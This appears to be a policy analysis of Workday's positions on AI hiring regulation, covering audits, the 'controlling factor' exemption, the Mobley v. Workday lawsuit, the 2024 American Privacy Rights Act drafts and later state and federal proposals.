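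Workday supported this by citing a White House research plan, which had noted that auditing would be hard to scale without standards, and a letter from 23 state attorneys general, who wanted audits to follow common criteria. The letter, as Workday describes it, is a stronger reason to write the standards than to leave audits out of the law until they exist.

Critics respond that self-assessment lets a company judge its own product. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told The Record that it creates "potential conflicts of interest". In late 2022, the ACLU of New Jersey had already called for two measures that the American Data Privacy and Protection Act would not have required: independent auditors with real access to companies' internal systems, and the withdrawal of tools when an evaluation found potential bias.

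Workday replied that the impact assessment is a "tried and tested tool". That doesn't answer the objection, because the missing standards are a problem for self-assessment too. If nobody agrees on how to measure bias in a ranking tool, the company that built it can choose the measure that makes it look least biased. An outside auditor can at least check whether the company ran the tests it describes and reported all the results.

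A narrow audit is also possible before anyone agrees on standards for a broad one. New York City's Local Law 144, which Workday cites with approval for its treatment of human decision-makers, requires an independent auditor to compare how a hiring tool selects or scores people of different sexes and races. The audit leaves out a lot, including age and disability, but it is clear what the auditor has to calculate. Workday's argument is good against a vague duty to "audit AI" but much weaker against a specific test like this one.

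### Tools that decide and tools that assist

The most important limit in Workday's proposals concerns human involvement. In its June 2023 paper, Workday argued that a tool that replaces human decisions is riskier than one that informs them, because it can make many more decisions, faster and without human judgment. It said that an informed person who stays "in the loop" controls the outcome and answers for it. Lannin told the Senate that Workday's own tools "enrich" human decisions and do not automate them.

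This argument has some merit. A recruiter who reads every application and uses a score as a second opinion can catch the tool's mistakes. Lannin said on the podcast with Morse that Workday marks AI recommendations on the screen and that users can change or ignore them. Without a distinction of this kind, a law might also cover a search box or a spreadsheet.

But hiring involves many decisions, and a person can control some of them without controlling the rest. Suppose 800 people apply for a job. A tool ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and picks ten people to interview. The recruiter chose those ten, but the ranking alone determined the outcome for the 750 applicants whose applications nobody read.

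Scherer told The Record that the "controlling factor" wording "creates a loophole that swallows the entire law". The critics argued that no company would volunteer that software controlled its hiring, and that without an audit nobody could easily prove it did. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, added that an employer claiming the exemption would not have to tell workers about the tool. Workday replied by repeating that having an informed, accountable human "in control" makes a real difference.

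The draft makes the problem worse by defining a covered tool as one "specifically developed and marketed to, or specifically modified to be the controlling factor", so the test depends largely on what the developer intended and advertised. If an employer bought a tool sold as an aid but never looked below the top 50 applicants, the rules might not apply. Workday itself says that developers do not control how customers use their products, which is a good reason not to make the developer's intentions the test.

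Workday's internal practice is stricter than its draft. According to Lannin, the company treats any AI tool intended for consequential decisions, including hiring, as high-risk, even though it says those tools only assist people. If Workday's own reviewers consider assistive tools high-risk, it is hard to see why a law should not cover them.

Other legal tests set different boundaries. The table applies four of them to a tool that rates an applicant "low" and shows the rating to a recruiter, who then decides.

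| Test | What it covers | The "low" rating |
|---|---|---|
| American Data Privacy and Protection Act | Algorithms that make a decision or help a human make one | Covered in principle, but the bill excluded ordinary applicant data |
| Workday's model bill | Tools made or modified to be the controlling factor | Probably not covered |
| New York City's Local Law 144, as Workday summarises it | Tools that overrule or outweigh human judgment | Depends on how much weight the employer gives it |
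| The court in *Mobley v. Workday* | Software that takes part in the decision | Enough for the claim to go ahead |

Workday therefore took the idea of consequential risk from the 2022 bill but left out the bill's broad definition of an algorithm.

### Mobley v. Workday

The last row of the table comes from a lawsuit against Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued in 2023 after employers using Workday's software had rejected more than 100 of his applications. He alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He applied for one job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection within an hour, according to Judge Rita Lin's July 2024 ruling in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The timing suggests that no human read the application, but he could have failed a fixed rule set by the employer.

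Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, but found that Mobley had not adequately alleged intentional discrimination. She warned against drawing an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers, in a passage that Epstein Becker Green quotes.

Workday later argued that it does not recommend or screen out applicants. Lin rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), which let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join his age claim. She held that taking part in a decision includes more than automatically rejecting someone, and that a "low" match score could count as denying a recommendation. But she also said that if Workday's software merely applied criteria the employer had chosen, it would be no different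 from a spreadsheet, and Workday would not be liable as an agent.

These early rulings address whether the plaintiffs' allegations could support a claim, and no court has found that Workday's tools discriminate. Because the rulings concern liability for discrimination, a legislature could reasonably choose a narrower test for deciding which tools need an impact assessment. But the rulings weaken Workday's claim that a developer has no part in consequential decisions.

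Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Lin let claims under California law and a federal disability claim go ahead. Workday called the allegations false and said its tools do not make hiring decisions. On 10 November it asked her to refuse to certify nationwide classes and to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject, and that there is no evidence, for most of the 15,000, that its AI scored them. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

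## The American Privacy Rights Act and later bills, 2024 to 2026

Senator Cantwell, whose opposition had helped stop the 2022 bill, co-wrote the next one. On 7 April 2024 she and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, who by then chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released a draft of the American Privacy Rights Act. The draft borrowed much from the 2022 bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) describes. It again combined preemption with a private right of action, but dropped the two-year wait before individuals could sue. At a House hearing on 17 April, every witness agreed that the draft was the "best chance" for progress on privacy.

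The draft also gave people a right that the 2022 bill had lacked, to opt out when a company used an algorithm to make a consequential decision about them. Job applicants could use this right directly, unlike the 2022 bill's impact assessments.

### Three drafts

The House committee released a second draft on 21 May and a third on 20 June.

| | 7 April | 21 May | 20 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on discriminatory uses of data | Yes | Yes | No |
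| Covered algorithm | Any computational process that uses covered data to make a decision or help a human make one | An advanced process that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion in a consequential decision | No rules on algorithms |
| Impact assessment | Yearly, for large data holders whose algorithms pose a consequential risk of harm | Yes, with changes | No |
| Design evaluation | Before deployment, with a copy to the FTC | Before deployment, with a copy to NTIA unless an independent auditor did the work | No |
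| Opt-out | Notice and a right to opt out | Notice and a right to a human decision, with exceptions for technology and cost | No |

The April text of the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024) closely followed the 2022 bill in its ban on discrimination and its two assessment duties. The main change was to the definition of a covered algorithm, which now included statistics and "other data processing" as well as machine learning, so a spreadsheet formula that scored loan applications could have qualified.

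The second draft, the 21 May text of the *American Privacy Rights Act of 2024*, was narrower, covering only advanced techniques whose outputs are "not predetermined", which would exclude most spreadsheets. It still covered more software than the "controlling factor" test in Workday's model state bill, because software that ranks applicants substantially assists a recruiter, whatever its developer intended.

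Under the May draft, a developer that hired an independent auditor for its design evaluation did not have to share the result with NTIA, according to the *American Privacy Rights Act Cheat Sheet*. This gave developers an incentive to use an auditor, whereas Workday had argued against requiring one. The Record's *With protections against AI bias removed* reported that the original April draft required large companies to get impact assessments from independent third parties, but the text of that draft has no such requirement.

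A House subcommittee approved the second draft by voice vote on 23 May, as Akin's *E&C Subcommittee Advances Privacy Bill with Revised Covered Algorithms Provision* (2024) reports. Republicans still disagreed over the private right of action.

### The opt-out and job applicants

In April the employment law firm Fisher Phillips warned employers that the opt-out could be an "absolute game-changer", because they would have to tell applicants about their use of AI and decide without it for anyone who objected. HRMorning's *The American Privacy Rights Act* (2024) gave personnel managers a similar warning but noted that the bill excluded employee data.

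The two points seem unlikely to both be true of ordinary screening. Under the April draft, a decision was consequential only if it "uses covered data", and an algorithm was covered only if it also used covered data. The definition of covered data excluded information about job applicants, as it had in 2022. So an employer that ranked applicants using only their application forms would probably not have had to give them notice or an opt-out.

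But the exclusion was slightly narrower than before. The 2022 bill had excluded applicants' data that an employer used solely for purposes "related to" the application, and the April draft changed this to purposes "necessary for" it. An applicant could have argued that ranking software is not necessary, since recruiters can read applications themselves. The employer would have answered that the test applies to the purpose, choosing whom to hire, not the method. The employer's reading seems to me to fit the wording better, but a court could have disagreed.

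The opt-out would have applied more clearly to data from outside the hiring process, such as applicants' shopping histories. If the bill's limits on new uses of data had let a retailer rank applicants by these histories at all, the retailer would have had to tell each applicant about the software, explain how it worked and what outcomes it could produce, and not use it on anyone who objected.

The April draft did not explain what should happen after an applicant opted out. Fisher Phillips asked whether the employer would need to offer an alternative process, and whether one opt-out could force it to scrap a system that processes everyone's data together. Opt-outs are especially awkward when a system ranks applicants, because a recruiter has to find some way to compare the unranked applicant with the ranked ones. The opt-out section did not require anyone to read the unranked application.

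The May draft dealt with this by giving people the right to have a human make the decision. But a company could refuse if a human decision was "demonstrably impracticable" for technological reasons or "prohibitively costly", as long as it explained why in detail. Employers often buy screening software because they receive more applications than they can read, so those with the most applicants would have had the best case for refusing. That case would have been weaker if few people opted out, since reading a few extra applications costs little.

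The two drafts also differed on who owed the duty. The April draft placed it on any "entity" that used a covered algorithm to make or facilitate a consequential decision, and defined an entity as almost any person or organisation. That could have included a supplier like Workday when it ran a ranking tool for a customer, as well as small businesses, although Fisher Phillips told them they were exempt. The May draft placed the duty on covered entities, which excluded small businesses and suppliers acting for their customers. This would have made the employer responsible, in line with the distinction between controllers and processors that Workday had long defended.

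The May definition of a consequential decision probably excluded job advertising as well. The April definition had included offers made "through advertisement", but the May definition required a decision that determines whether someone is eligible for a job or gets one. An algorithm that shows warehouse jobs mostly to men is unlikely to meet that requirement.

### The removal in June

The third draft cut the ban on discriminatory uses of data, the assessments and evaluations, and the opt-out. According to The Record, the deleted civil-rights and algorithm sections filled 13 of the previous draft's 174 pages.

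The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, commented on all three drafts. In April SIIA (2024) praised the bill's "clearer guidelines for AI impact assessments" as an improvement on the 2022 bill. In May it welcomed the clarifications about which AI tools needed more scrutiny. In June it listed the removal of the algorithm provisions, "including the opt-out right", first among the positive changes. These statements are compatible, since a company can prefer clear rules to vague ones and still prefer to have no rules at all. But they suggest that SIIA's earlier praise was not support for having such rules.

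Civil-rights groups had backed the bill partly because of the provisions the committee removed. David Brody of the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law had told Congress that the opt-out was one of the bill's "key improvements over previous legislation". After the removal, his organisation urged its supporters to oppose the bill. Eric Null of the Center for Democracy and Technology told The Record that the change would make it "nearly impossible for civil society to support the bill". Fifty-five national organisations asked the committee to postpone its vote and restore the protections, and said they would otherwise campaign against it.

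Null mainly argued that limits on data collection work less well without a ban on discrimination. A lender might collect only the data it needs and still use it to treat Black borrowers worse. Civil-rights laws already prohibit much of this, but the deleted ban would have covered goods and services in general and given the FTC a role in finding violations.

Joe Jones of the IAPP told The Record that the removal was probably the result of "horse trading", and that adding too much to a bill can delay or derail it. The trade may have won the support of Frank Pallone, who had sponsored the 2022 bill with similar provisions but had not clearly backed the earlier 2024 drafts. He was one of two Democrats among the four sponsors when McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill as H.R. 8818 on 25 June.

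The removal may also have helped states keep their own laws on algorithms, such as the one Colorado had passed in May. The April draft preempted state requirements "covered by the provisions" of the federal act. Under that wording, an act with no rules on algorithms would have been a weaker basis for overriding those laws.

The committee may have removed the provisions to save the bill, but on 27 June it cancelled that day's vote, reportedly with little notice, according to Hunton's *House Committee Postpones Markup Amid New Privacy Bill Updates* (2024). McMorris Rodgers repeated her support for the bill, but it lapsed when the Congress ended in January 2025.

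### Workday's position on the 2024 bill

Workday appears to have made no public statement for or against the American Privacy Rights Act. Its lobbying report to the U.S. Senate for January to March 2024 lists "privacy" under three headings (computers, trade and science), but that quarter ended a week before Cantwell and McMorris Rodgers released their draft of the bill. The bill is also missing from ProPublica's list of bills named in Workday's reports. This is only weak evidence that Workday didn't lobby on it, because the list's latest entries are from that same quarter.

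Even a complete set of reports might not show whether Workday lobbied on the drafts. The bill had no number until 25 June, so a lobbyist who discussed it in April or May could have accurately listed the subject as "privacy".

Trade associations' statements on the bill do not establish Workday's own position. Workday's advocacy report for 2025 does not list SIIA among its associations, though that does not show whether Workday was a member in 2024. The report does list the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which criticised the bill's algorithm provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service. Workday was publicly recommending impact assessments at the time, so its views on algorithms differed from the Chamber's in at least one respect. The advocacy report acknowledges that such differences arise and describes Workday's policy of working with associations "to drive alignment".

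On a later Workday podcast, apparently from 2026, Chandler Morse described telling applicants about AI as normal practice among companies that use it in hiring. He said that Workday's policy proposals draw on such practices, and he again recommended impact assessments. His comments suggest that Workday could have accepted the opt-out section's duty to give notice. They do not show what Workday thought of the section's other requirement, letting applicants refuse the software, which would have affected its products much more.

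### California's rules on automated decisions

California can regulate hiring software through its existing privacy law. The law has covered applicants' and employees' data since 2023, and the state's privacy agency wrote rules on automated decisions under it. In 2024 the agency objected that the federal bill might preempt those rules. According to the Congressional Research Service, it cited a draft rule that would have let people opt out of having their data used to train automated decision systems.

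The objection was reasonable, but the threat to the hiring rules was less clear. The federal bill preserved state laws on the privacy of employees and their information, and California could have argued that these included its rules on applicants.

California's final regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. That part covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To fall outside it, an employer needs a person who understands the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. This standard resembles Workday's distinction between tools that decide and tools that assist, but it depends on what the employer does, not on how the developer markets the tool. A recruiter who never opens the applications ranked below the top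 50 would struggle to meet the standard for those applicants.

The regulations give people a right to opt out, but an employer need not offer it to applicants if the tool only assesses how well they could do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. This exception gives employers a reason to test their tools, but it leaves many applicants without the choice that the federal drafts of April and May 2024 appeared to offer.

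### Federal proposals since 2025

In February 2025 Brett Guthrie, the new chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, set up a working group of Republicans to develop another privacy law. The group asked the public how a federal law should account for state rules on AI and automated decisions.

That July, the software association BSA told a Senate subcommittee that Congress should pass a privacy law "worthy of preempting existing state laws". Kate Goodloe, who testified for BSA, suggested building it from the common features of 20 state laws and stressed the distinction between controllers and processors. She also asked for AI protections that could adapt as technology changes.

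Workday has close ties to BSA. In 2025 it paid the association $115,000 that went to lobbying or political work, more than it paid any other trade association for that purpose. Goodloe's testimony also matches Workday's requests since 2018 for a national law and separate duties for suppliers. But Workday's public statements are much less explicit about preemption than her testimony, so her position on it represents BSA's view and not necessarily Workday's.

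A law based on Goodloe's model might do little about hiring software. HRMorning reported in 2024 that California's was the only state privacy law to cover personnel data. If Congress copied the provisions most state laws share, it would probably leave out applicants' data for a third time.

The provisions that the committee deleted in 2024 have since reappeared elsewhere, as Jones predicted. H.R. 6356, the *Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025*, covers discrimination, evaluations before deployment, impact assessments afterwards, human alternatives to algorithms, and relations between developers and deployers. Its supporters can pass these rules without winning agreement on a whole privacy law, but they lose the bargain that had persuaded businesses to negotiate, in which companies would accept new duties in return for a single national standard.

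States have meanwhile regulated workplace AI through employment law. From October 2026, employers in Connecticut cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by blaming an AI tool, according to HRMorning. In September California's governor signed laws limiting how employers use AI to monitor, evaluate and lay off workers. A federal privacy law that excluded employee data and preserved state employment laws, as the 2022 and 2024 bills did, would probably leave such rules in place and so give Workday's customers less uniformity than the phrase "national standard" suggests.

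### Workday's lobbying in 2026

Workday (2026) reported spending $300,000 on federal lobbying across all subjects from January to March 2026. Privacy appears once, in a list with AI, data localisation, cross-border data flows, cybersecurity and IT modernisation. Two years earlier it had appeared under three headings. The change may indicate that privacy had become a lower priority for Workday, though lobbyists have a lot of freedom in how they describe their work.

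The only bill the report mentions is about workforce training. It does not mention H.R. 6356 or the SECURE Data Act, a privacy bill from 2026. On the podcast, Morse cited a federal bill on labour-market data and a state bill on hiring for skills as examples of legislation Workday had drafted. He said policymakers were shifting their attention from rules for AI to its effects on jobs.

On its current policy page, Workday still supports privacy legislation in general terms. It calls privacy "a fundamental right" and backs strong privacy laws around the world, but does not mention a US federal privacy law there or say whether Congress should override state laws on privacy or AI.
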